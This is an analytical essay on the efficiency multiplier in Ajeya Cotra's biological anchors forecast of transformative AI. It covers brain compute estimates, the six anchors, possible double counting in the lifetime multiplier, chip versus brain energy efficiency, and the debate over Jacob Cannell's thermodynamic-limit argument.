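# How Efficient Machine Learning Is Compared with Brains, and What That Does to Compute-Based AI Forecasts

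## The forecast and the quantities it compares

The biological anchors method forecasts when artificial intelligence will change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, estimates how much computation a digital computer would need to do the brain's work, and uses that estimate to work out the cost of training a comparable machine. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, Cotra quantified the term as economic growth ten times as fast as today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

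Any argument from brains to machines must assume how many operations a human-designed system needs compared with a brain doing the same job. Cotra's forecast multiplies the brain-derived quantity by a number called the efficiency multiplier. A value of 10 means that the machine needs ten times as many operations as the brain estimate, and a value below 1 means that the machine is more efficient than the brain.

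Cotra forecast transformative AI using a proxy, the "transformative model", meaning a single trained model that would have the required effect on the world if people ran many copies of it. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with the designs and training methods of 2020, then estimated when some developer could afford that much. She told Filan that the proxy could make the forecast too late or too early. Several specialised models might together transform the economy before any single one could, or the computation might become affordable while suitable training data and environments were still missing.

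The affordability part rests on three trends, according to a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed (Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three years), hardware gets cheaper (its price halves about every two and a half years), and developers spend more, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. According to the online discussion of the *Draft report on AI timelines*, the test for any given year compares the 2020 requirement, adjusted for algorithmic progress, with the computation a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars available. John Crox checked these 2020 assumptions against data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra had underestimated the combined yearly growth, as reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

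The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made earlier forecasts from brain hardware by estimating when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. The usual objection was that this hardware would be useless without the right software. Cotra also estimated how much computation it would take to find that software through training, which uses computation and data to produce a program that nobody knows how to write by hand. When she released the work in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the quantitative estimates "very much in flux".

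### Units

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. Working out 2.5 × 4 + 1 takes two FLOP. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the rate. Because the figures are so large, researchers write them in shorthand, such as 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

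*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives two machines of that year for scale. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4e17 FLOP/s. Fugaku is therefore about 4,000 times as fast as a V100, a difference of between three and four orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

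Inference compute is the computation spent on running a finished model, and training compute is the total spent on making it. Training compute can be far larger. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A V100 at peak speed would finish that training in a little over a day and could label 10,000 pictures a second. Training takes more compute because it runs the model repeatedly on many examples and adjusts it along the way.

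Cotra measures a model's computation per subjective second rather than per second of clock time, because a computer can run the same model quickly or slowly. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much input or output as a human does in one second. People read ordinary prose at three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. In an example that Epoch AI quotes from Cotra, a model runs at 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but processes 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, so it does about as much computation per subjective second as a person. Cotra also uses subjective seconds to measure experience. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which Cotra converts to about 100 billion subjective seconds of reading.

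### The brain estimate

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computation from Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods. The first, to which he gave the most weight, was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The second was to scale up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate. The third was to derive an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation, and the fourth was to work from how much information the brain's parts exchange.

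Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of the longer study, starts from roughly 1e11 neurons joined by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections across which neurons signal. Each neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Simple models of how one arrival affects the receiving neuron use about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, so the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire, which gives the same range across 1e11 neurons.

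The central value of 1e15 FLOP/s comes from the middle of these inputs. Cotra told Filan that each synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of 1 to 10 operations each time. Either 1e14 synapses at 10 operations or 1e15 synapses at 1 operation gives 1e15 FLOP/s. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processes inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as many operations as the events at one synapse to change the total.

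This estimate is not very firm, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The compute needed for learning, the slow changes in synapses that store experience, is a large uncertainty. He also leaves chemical signals, other cell types and local electric fields out of the total, mostly because they are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary spikes. Some evidence points far higher. For example, one attempt to reproduce a single neuron's behaviour with a deep neural network would, scaled to the whole brain, suggest about 1e21 FLOP/s. Other evidence points lower, since neurons are noisy and redundant, and the brain evolved within limits on volume, energy and genome size that computer designers don't share. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger, but concedes that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely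 than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that the chance of needing more than 1e21 is less than 10%.

The estimate is of how much compute would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. If an existing brick bridge over a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to bridge the river, but 50,000 might also be enough. Similarly, a compute budget that covers a working model of the brain is large enough for the brain's tasks, given the right software, but a cleverer design might need far less. The brain need not perform anything like floating point operations for the estimate to hold. However, memory and data transfer within the machine must keep pace with the arithmetic, and in practice they are often the tighter limit.

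### The anchors, and where the multiplier enters

A rate of 1e15 FLOP/s measures the compute used to run a system. To estimate the compute needed to train one, Cotra needed a view of how much "training" went into the brain. No single interpretation is obviously right, so she used six, known as the biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor uses the computation one brain performs from birth to about age 32, which is 1e24 FLOP (1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds). The evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra estimates this at 1e41 FLOP by assuming that 1e21 animals were alive at any time over about 1e16 seconds, each with a nervous system like a small worm's.

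Three neural network anchors estimate the compute needed to train an artificial network that performs about as much computation per second as the brain, assuming that data needs grow with network size as they do for existing networks. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon may be no longer than a sentence for a true-or-false question about that sentence, but could be months for a skill such as running a research project. The short-horizon anchor centres on about 32 subjective seconds, the medium one on about nine subjective hours and the long one on about a subjective year. The genome anchor uses the same brain-based estimate of computation per second and a long horizon, but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training)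 as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8.

For the neural network and genome anchors Cotra uses one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model, in FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P, and Cotra's central value for α is about 0.8. The multiplier acts on F, which she sets at about 1e16, ten times the brain estimate. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of the method, Holden Karnofsky says this margin allows for the possibility that "digital brains" are less efficient than human ones.

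In the neural network anchors, the margin also raises training compute a second time, through the parameter count P. Cotra assumes that P rises in proportion to running cost F, with one parameter for every 30 or so FLOP per subjective second, which gives a model of about 3e14 parameters. If F is ten times larger, so is P. With α at 0.8, the number of training examples then rises about sixfold, and total training compute rises about sixtyfold. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude of training compute for each order of magnitude of running cost. The genome anchor doesn't have this second effect because it sets P independently of F. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use F, so the margin multiplies their totals directly.

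| Anchor | What the multiplier acts on | Cotra's median training requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Total computation of one brain from birth to 32 | 1e27 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Running cost, and through it model size and data | 1e31 |
| Genome | Running cost only | 3e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Running cost, and through it model size and data | 3e34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Running cost, and through it model size and data | 1e38 |
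| Evolution | Total computation of all nervous systems | 1e41 |

The lifetime figure is the median before Cotra assigned less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already have bought. That correction raised it to about 1e28, but the medians still span thirteen orders of magnitude. The short and long neural network anchors differ only in their horizon, so much of that spread is unrelated to the relative efficiency of brains and machines.

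The multiplier is always awkward to interpret because it appears in the formula only as a product with the brain estimate. A brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s and a multiplier of 10 give a compute requirement of 1e16 FLOP/s, as do an estimate of 1e14 and a multiplier of 100. So when a machine matches some human ability with a tenth of the operations that the brain estimate would assign to that ability, the machine may be ten times as efficient as the brain, or the estimate of 1e15 may be ten times too high. The second explanation is always plausible, because Carlsmith estimated a sufficient budget and leaned towards the true requirement being lower.

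## How the report sets the multiplier

Cotra derived the multiplier on running cost in Part 1 of her report and reused it in Part 3, where she works out the training requirements. Her reasoning, which she summarized in her interview with Filan, starts from a "virtual human", a program that can do what a person working remotely can do, about as well, cheaply and quickly. Cotra believes such a program would be transformative, but that something less would probably be enough. A transformative model might beat people at some tasks, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

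### Running cost: minus one, plus two

Cotra told Filan that if human designs were as good as evolution's, "maybe we could shave off an order of magnitude", because the model needn't be as powerful as a brain or do as many things. That lowers the brain estimate from 1e15 FLOP/s to 1e14. But human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude (OOM) worse than evolved ones, so she then adds 2 OOM and arrives at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. The net multiplier is 10, or +1 OOM.

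The +2 comes from comparisons such as the one between cameras and eyes. Filan found it odd that people, who are much smarter than random mutation, should do worse than nature. Cotra answered that evolution had billions of years, while a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred years. She also conceded that the gap depends on the measure, since solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to make.

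The −1 step is about how much ability a machine needs to transform the economy, and the +2 step is about how well people build machines. Someone who accepts the +2 but thinks a transformative machine needs full human ability would use 1e17, while someone who accepts the −1 but thinks artificial networks already match the brain operation for operation would use 1e14. Two people can also agree on 1e16 while disagreeing about both steps. Evidence from vision networks or game-playing programs can test only the +2, because comparing a network with a brain on the same task can't show how many of the brain's abilities a transformative model could do without. Cotra offered the −1 to Filan as a "maybe", without a calculation.

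Even the +2 covers more than the compute needed to run a model. In the interview, Cotra applies it to "architectures and optimization algorithms", meaning both the design of a network and the method that trains it. A poor training method can increase the compute needed to run a model, because developers may need a larger network to get the same performance. But it also needs more data, which Cotra accounts for elsewhere. Part of machine learning's inefficiency could therefore be counted twice in the forecast, once in the size of the model and again in the amount of experience it needs.

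Cotra meant the multiplier of 10 for 2020 only. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would have been the same in 1980, but a network with that many FLOP/s would have been much less useful then, so any multiplier needs a date. Her forecast handles later improvement separately, as algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when data for 2020 to 2025 put the figure at about 200%. A reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, argues that she also got the compute requirement seriously wrong. The two errors are hard to distinguish using the outcome alone, because setting the multiplier too high for 2020 and underestimating later progress both make the predicted date too late.

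Cotra allows about 3 OOM on either side of the central value, so the multiplier runs from 0.01 to 10,000. At the low end, a machine does the job with a hundredth of the operations in the brain estimate. The values under debate, −1 and +2 OOM, are both well inside that range. Cotra told Filan that her final estimate of training compute spans about 22 OOM once the other uncertainties are included.

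### The lifetime anchor: plus three

The lifetime anchor needs a different multiplier because it starts from a different quantity, the 1e24 FLOP that one brain performs by age 32. This multiplier is how many times more computation people would need to train a machine to a comparable level. Cotra thought it must be larger than the factor of 10 she had used for the computation needed to run one, and she gave four reasons.

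One is that existing models learn from far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of reading. Among game-playing programs, OpenAI Five practised for about 200 lifetimes and AlphaStar for about 10,000. None of these models was transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect that a transformative one would need much less data.

Model size also counts twice in the neural network anchors, where each additional OOM of compute needed to run the model adds about 2 OOM to training compute. A multiplier that acts directly on training compute should reflect both effects.

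The manufacturing argument uses a survey by Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, who compared human technologies with natural counterparts. He found that the technologies tend to be 1 to 3 OOM worse in energy use while running, but 3 to 5 OOM worse in what they cost to make. Cotra considers the brain's FLOP/s somewhat like the energy an organism uses from day to day, and its lifetime computation more like the energy needed to build the organism. If so, the larger gap applies to lifetime computation.

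Cotra's remaining reason is that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of languages, the edges of objects and simple physics. Researchers could try to build the same knowledge into a model, but finding out how might take trial and error, which uses computation. Without that knowledge, the model would have to do some extra learning at the start.

From these Cotra settled, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, on a median multiplier of about 1,000 (3 OOM), which puts the median training requirement at about 1e27 FLOP. This means she gave even odds that 1,000 times a lifetime's computation would be enough. She gave the multiplier a standard deviation of about 5 OOM and a long upper tail. On a symmetrical curve with the same median and standard deviation, about two-thirds of the probability would lie between a hundredth of a lifetime's computation and a hundred million lifetimes'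 worth. The long upper tail makes very large values more likely than they would be on that curve.

The width of 5 OOM comes from her views on algorithmic progress, not from biological measurements. It is close to the spread she used for running compute, which was 3 OOM on either side. Each OOM of running compute adds nearly 2 OOM of training compute, so that spread becomes between 5 and 6 OOM on either side. The same conversion narrows the gap between the central values. In the neural network anchors, multiplying running compute by 10 multiplies training compute by about 60. The lifetime anchor's multiplier of 1,000 therefore raises training compute about 17 times as much, rather than the 100 times suggested by comparing 1,000 with 10.

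### Do the four reasons count the same gap twice?

Training compute is the computation per second of experience multiplied by the seconds of experience. The lifetime multiplier therefore splits into two ratios:

Lifetime multiplier = (model's FLOP per subjective second ÷ 1e15) × (model's subjective seconds of training ÷ 1e9)

Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to run the model makes the first ratio 10. Using GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading for the second ratio gives a product of 1,000, the figure she chose. Using AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes would give 100,000. Her report doesn't present the calculation this way, but doing so shows where the four reasons overlap.

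The four reasons aren't independent, because three of them involve the second ratio, the need for more experience. The amount of data that existing models need is a direct observation of that ratio. Inborn knowledge is one possible explanation of it, because a learner that starts with less has more to learn, and GPT-3's 100 lifetimes already include whatever it had to learn from nothing. Model size affects both ratios, but it affects the second through the amount of data a model needs, so it partly repeats the first reason. The manufacturing comparison is a separate and much rougher estimate of the whole product, based on an analogy with other technologies.

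Inborn knowledge does add to the computation needed if researchers spend computation on failed attempts to build it in, though this wouldn't appear in a finished model's training total. The argument that a model must catch up on inborn knowledge is weaker than it looks, because Cotra describes the catching up as a constant amount of extra learning. That amount would have to equal nine lifetimes of computation to raise the requirement tenfold.

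Cotra didn't add the reasons together, so their overlap distorts her estimate less than it could have. Adding 2 OOM for GPT-3's data, 2 for model size and 3 for the low end of the manufacturing gap would give at least 7 OOM before counting inborn knowledge. Her 3 OOM is at the bottom of the manufacturing range, and the data and running-cost figures alone support at least that much. It also happens to equal the midpoint of the manufacturing range, 4 OOM, minus the 1 OOM for reduced ability. The overlap should still lower confidence in the number, because four reasons that mostly point to one fact are weaker evidence than four separate ones, but it doesn't by itself show that 1,000 is too high.

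There is a better argument that the multiplier is too low, if one takes the data trends seriously. The short-horizon neural network anchor has a median of 1e31 FLOP, which is 10 million times one lifetime's computation. A factor of 10 comes from the model using more computation per subjective second than the brain estimate, and the remaining factor of a million comes from more experience. If the model runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the lifetime anchor's multiplier allows only 100 lifetimes of experience. The model would then have to become transformative after training on about as much text as GPT-3.

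Cotra acknowledges this tension. She thinks the lifetime anchor is most likely to come true through a much smaller model, which would run at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and get useful feedback every 1 to 10 seconds. That implies a multiplier of between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 for running compute, far below her central value of 10 and outside her range of 3 orders of magnitude on either side. She calls this quite unlikely, partly because it doesn't fit the evidence from other technologies. The alternative is a large model that needs vastly less data than the trends predict, which she also thinks is unlikely. Her multiplier of 1,000 for the lifetime anchor is a compromise. She was trying to assume, for the sake of argument, that a human lifetime was the right place to start, but the data needs of existing models are evidence that it isn't.

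Another kind of double counting arises after the multiplier is set, when the anchors are weighted. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes three steps for each anchor: find a starting quantity in biology, adjust it, and decide how much weight the anchor deserves. The data gap influenced the last two steps. It helped move the lifetime anchor's median up by 3 OOM, and it was one of the reasons Cotra gave Filan for reducing the anchor's weight, since models trained on a task "always take longer to learn that task than humans do". She gave the anchor 5% of the total weight.

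She also used market evidence twice. She reasoned that if 1e24 FLOP were enough, some rich company would already have trained a transformative model. She therefore set the probability of anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, and the corrected median of 1e28 FLOP implies a multiplier of 10,000. She then took the lost 30% as a reason to trust the anchor less, which is legitimate because a hypothesis deserves less belief if it gave much of its probability to outcomes now ruled out. Using the data gap twice is harder to defend. The first use adjusted the hypothesis to fit what existing models need, so the adjusted hypothesis should lose less credit for failing to fit.

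The weights given to the anchors affect the near-term probabilities more than the median year. Cotra tried giving all six anchors equal weight and found that the median year changed little. When Filan pressed her, she agreed that the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years was quite different under equal weights. The lifetime anchor has most of its influence in those early years.

In Cotra's calculation, the brain figures give 1e24 FLOP. A factor of 1,000, which already includes the poor efficiency of human technology, raises this to 1e27, and the market argument alone takes the median from 1e27 to 1e28. Epoch AI instead describes 1e27 as the estimate derived from the brain figures, and then offers the poor efficiency of human technology as a reason for thinking it too low. A reader who started from 1e27 and adjusted it for that inefficiency would count the inefficiency twice.

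### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor reuses the multiplier of 10 on the compute needed to run the model, including its spread. Cotra says that, for simplicity, she did not adjust the central estimate of the anchor's other biological quantity, the size of the human genome. She allowed 3 orders of magnitude on either side of it to match the estimate of running compute. In a footnote she adds that a more careful treatment would consider how human-designed architectures compare with the genome, and what share of the genome matters for building a brain.

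Leaving the genome figure unadjusted means assuming that engineers could specify a brain-sized system as compactly as DNA does, which is a strong assumption, given that Cotra expects running the system to take 10 times as much compute as the brain uses. Ordinary networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, while a genome-like design would need millions. Cotra is quite sceptical that researchers could find such a design quickly. She estimates that if the genome limited the amount of learning required, training a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain to pick up new video games as well as a person would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, against about $200 million for an ordinary network. Nobody had managed this despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. She gave the anchor 10% of the weight, but didn't change the multiplier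 in response to this evidence.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra compares human engineers with natural selection as ways of searching for a mind. She starts from 1e41 FLOP, accounts for her uncertainty about how artificial designs compare with brains, and applies a further factor with a median of 0 orders of magnitude (OOM), a standard deviation of about 5 OOM and a long lower tail. The median remains about 1e41 FLOP, so the net multiplier is about 1.

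Cotra thinks people can search for intelligent designs better than natural selection does, although the unadjusted median, taken alone, would imply otherwise. She mentions straightforward ways to improve on evolution, such as using smaller populations and giving clearer signals of which designs are better. The long lower tail reflects that possibility, but she left the median alone for other reasons. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other and wanted to keep the report simple. She might also have underestimated evolution's computation by leaving out the precursors of neurons, or the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals, and she calls her choice of median "an easy fudge" to make up for this. She also expected some machine learning researchers to argue for far more computation than evolution used.

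Cotra's other reason is that lowering the evolution anchor by more than 3 orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon neural network anchor, which has a median of 1e38. She found this strange, because the evolution anchor is supposed to describe a world in which human training methods are less efficient than stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in many small steps. This is a sensible check on whether the six hypotheses keep their intended meanings, but it isn't evidence about efficiency, so the multiplier of 1 can't be used as an estimate of how engineers compare with evolution.

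| Anchor | Biological quantity | Central multiplier | Spread of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (all three horizons) | Brain's running rate, 1e15 FLOP/s | 10 | About 3 OOM on either side |
| Genome | Brain's running rate, 1e15 FLOP/s | 10 | About 3 OOM on either side |
| Genome | Genome size, 7.5e8 bytes | 1 | About 3 OOM on either side |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation to age 32, 1e24 FLOP | 1,000 | Standard deviation about 5 OOM, long upper tail |
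| Evolution | All nervous systems' computation, 1e41 FLOP | 1 | Standard deviation about 5 OOM, long lower tail |

None of these settings covers the possibility that the brain depends on some design that current methods can't reach with any feasible amount of compute. Cotra separately assigns about 10% to the chance that the requirement is larger than every anchor predicts. *A review of the bio anchors report*, written in April 2022, argues that much of the disagreement is about this possibility. Its author wrote in the discussion of the review that as long as the amount of "special sauce" in the brain is a free parameter, the rest of the calculation may not persuade people who think that amount is large. The author agreed with a commenter who summed up the dispute as a difference in intuitions, with the author at about 50%, Cotra at 10% and the commenter at 5% or less. For someone at 50%,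 changing the multiplier from 10 to 100 or to 1 affects only the half of the forecast in which scaling up existing methods works.

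## Hardware, algorithms, data and architecture: what "efficient" can mean

People who compare brains with computers use "efficient" for at least five different ratios. The table gives each as the machine's figure divided by the brain's, so a value above 1 always means the machine does worse.

| Ratio (machine ÷ brain) | What it mostly depends on | Where it belongs in Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
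| Joules per operation | Hardware | Price of computation |
| Operations to do a task once | Architecture and algorithm | Multiplier on running compute |
| Operations to learn a task | Training method, model size and amount of experience | Multiplier on lifetime computation |
| Subjective seconds of experience to learn a task | Learning rule, starting knowledge and quality of data | Number of training examples |
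| Energy or money to make the device | Manufacturing | Price of computation |

A multiplier stated in FLOP should contain only ratios of FLOP. For running compute, the ratio is the number of operations a machine uses on a task divided by the number that the brain estimate assigns to the same task. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise discusses whether neural networks use their computation more or less effectively than the brain. The lifetime multiplier compares the operations needed to learn, so it must also account for experience. Energy and manufacturing affect only the cost of each operation, so they don't belong in either multiplier.

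Suppose a forecaster includes energy use in the multiplier anyway. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, a V100, the graphics processor Carlsmith used for scale, uses roughly 300 times as many joules per operation as the brain. Multiplying the brain estimate by 300 gives a running requirement of 3e17 FLOP per subjective second. Training compute in the neural network anchors would rise about 30,000-fold, or 4.5 OOM, although the program hasn't changed. The requirement would then fall whenever the owner moved the same program to a newer chip.

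The mistake also counts electricity twice, since the cost of an operation already includes the power bill. Electricity is a small part of that cost. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, running a 300-watt V100 continuously for five years costs about $660, while the chip itself costs about $10,000. A chip can therefore be much less energy-efficient than a brain without adding much to the cost of computation.

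This bears on Cotra's 1 OOM penalty for machines, which raises her estimate from 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain to 1e16 for the model, because the Paul Christiano survey she drew on mostly compares devices by energy. Its computing entry puts the V100 1 to 2 OOM behind the brain in FLOP per watt. If one accepts the analogy, that is reasonable evidence of how far human devices in general trail evolved ones. It is not direct evidence of how many operations a machine needs, because Christiano takes the brain's operations as given and works out how much energy each one uses.

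### The brain against the chip

A watt is a joule per second, so dividing a processor's FLOP/s by its watts gives its operations per joule. Christiano puts the V100 at 50 trillion FLOP/s for 300 watts, or about 1.7e11 operations per joule, and the brain at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for 20 watts, or 5e13 per joule. By these figures, the brain performs about 300 times as many operations per joule as the V100.

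Christiano thinks this comparison is too generous to the brain by about a factor of ten. The V100 moves more data for each operation than simulating a brain would require, and he expects that chips could do almost ten times as much arithmetic for the same data movement. It also works with 16-bit numbers, while 8 bits are probably closer to the precision of the brain's operations, which he counts as another factor of 4. And the figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain is the top of his range, which starts at 1e14. Applied in full, these corrections multiply to 400 and would more than close the gap, but his best guess is that silicon is about 1.5 OOM less energy-efficient than the brain. He attributes the other 1 OOM of the original gap to arranging the computation so that people can program it more easily.

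As a historical comparison, he uses a Celeron, an Intel desktop processor from 2000. It performed 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts, making it nearly 4 OOM less energy-efficient than the V100 and more than 6 OOM less than the brain. He discounts the improvement from the Celeron to the V100 to about 3 OOM, or roughly 1 OOM every five years.

Newer chips have narrowed the gap further, though by how much depends on the number format. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists that chip at 2.25e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,000 watts. NVIDIA rates its 2025 Blackwell Ultra at 5e15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and up to 1,400 watts. It also describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip. The FLOP/s figures are peak rates and exclude the higher ones that manufacturers quote for networks in which many of the numbers are zero.

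| Processor | Number format | FLOP per joule | Brain's advantage if it does 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain's advantage if it does 1e14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeron (2000) | Not given | 2.5e7 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| V100 | 16-bit | 1.7e11 | 300 | 30 |
| B200, chip only | 16-bit | 2.3e12 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra, chip only | 8-bit | 3.6e12 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Rubin, whole site | 16-bit | 1.6e12 | 31 | 3.1 |
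| Rubin, whole site | 8-bit | 7e12 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Rubin, whole site | 4-bit | 1.4e13 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Rubin looks worse than the B200 at 16 bits only because its figure covers the whole site. SemiAnalysis estimates that the B200 draws about 1,700 watts when its share of supporting equipment is included, which makes the brain 38 times as efficient. At the precision Christiano used, the gap has therefore shrunk from 300 to between 20 and 40. At 8 bits the gap is about one order of magnitude, and Christiano's factor of 4 for precision no longer applies because the chip is already using lower-precision numbers. If the brain performs 1e14 FLOP/s, an 8-bit Rubin site is slightly more energy-efficient than the brain.

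The peak figures overstate the chips' efficiency because they assume the arithmetic units are always busy. A network with one parameter for each of 1e14 synapses, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about 350 Rubin chips. Those chips can perform about 6e18 FLOP/s at 8 bits, enough for 6,000 brains by the central estimate. To keep them busy, the operator would have to run thousands of copies of the network together, so that each parameter fetched from memory serves many copies at once. A single copy would leave most of the arithmetic units idle and be far less energy-efficient than the table indicates. The brain avoids this problem because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it.

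The gap between brains and computer hardware is much larger for the energy used to make them than for the energy used to run them. Christiano estimates that the fat and protein in a brain contain about 2 kilowatt-hours of energy. Twenty V100s match the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s and would cost $60,000 to make, at a guessed $3,000 each. That money would buy 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 6 OOM more energy than the brain contains. Christiano lowers the gap to about 5 OOM in his working, though he puts it at 4 in his summary table. Converting dollars to energy is crude because most of the money pays for other things, and Christiano acknowledges that it may overstate evolution's efficiency by up to an OOM.

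### Is the brain near the physical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for a conventional computer with the same energy budget. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* lists energy, space, speed, circuit size and learning among the kinds of efficiency he distinguishes. His argument about energy starts from Landauer's principle, the rule that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

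At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3e-21 joules, so 20 watts could power at most about 7e21 erasures a second. If the brain performs 1e15 operations a second, it uses enough energy for about 7 million erasures per operation. This makes the brain look very wasteful. According to a passage by Cannell quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

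Cannell objects that a synapse does much more than flip a bit. He treats it as an analogue multiplier with about 8 bits of precision, whose signal is carried by many charged particles that each add noise by behaving randomly. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles, so 8 bits take on the order of 100,000. At the small voltages neurons use, that comes to about 1e-15 joules per multiplication, or between 0.1 and 1 watt for a brain performing 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications a second.

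Wiring adds a similar amount. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which needs about 1e-19 joules to pass on a bit reliably. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, and he assumes it carries an average of 10 bits a second, which gives about 1 watt. His minimum for the whole brain is therefore 1 or 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he thinks it uses. Neuroscience offers some support for the general idea. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the theoretical neuroscientist Simon Laughlin describes information, noise and energy as linked at the thermodynamic level, and the article suggests that adding neurons or making them signal faster would soon run into physical limits.

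The wire model has not held up well. One commenter noted that ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2e-21 to 5e-21 joules per bit per nanometre, at least 20 times below Cannell's figure. The example shows that the figure isn't a general law, though not that tiny wires could do as well, because such cable is far thicker than anything in a brain or a chip. In 2023 Cannell and others funded a contest to check his claims, and one of the winning entries was a coaxial cable that would break his bound. The organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, concluded in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model was "likely invalid".

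The synapse argument is harder to settle. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one critic asked how the brain could be near the limit when a single spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions through the cell membrane, and the cell must then pump them all back. Cannell replied that this is roughly what it takes to store a connection strength, multiply by it and update it at a useful precision. Another commenter accepted that precise analogue multiplication takes a lot of energy, but said Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse contributes to thinking. If the brain could think as well with one-bit synapses, even an excellent 8-bit multiplier would waste energy.

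I̶t̶'s this last objection that matters most for the forecast.

Cannell legitimately uses the brain's energy budget to argue that the brain can't be doing many more operations than a modern graphics processor. This is an upper bound, like the one Carlsmith derived from physics, and it is only as reliable as the assumed minimum energy per operation. It can't be used to estimate how few operations a more efficient program would need for the same thinking.

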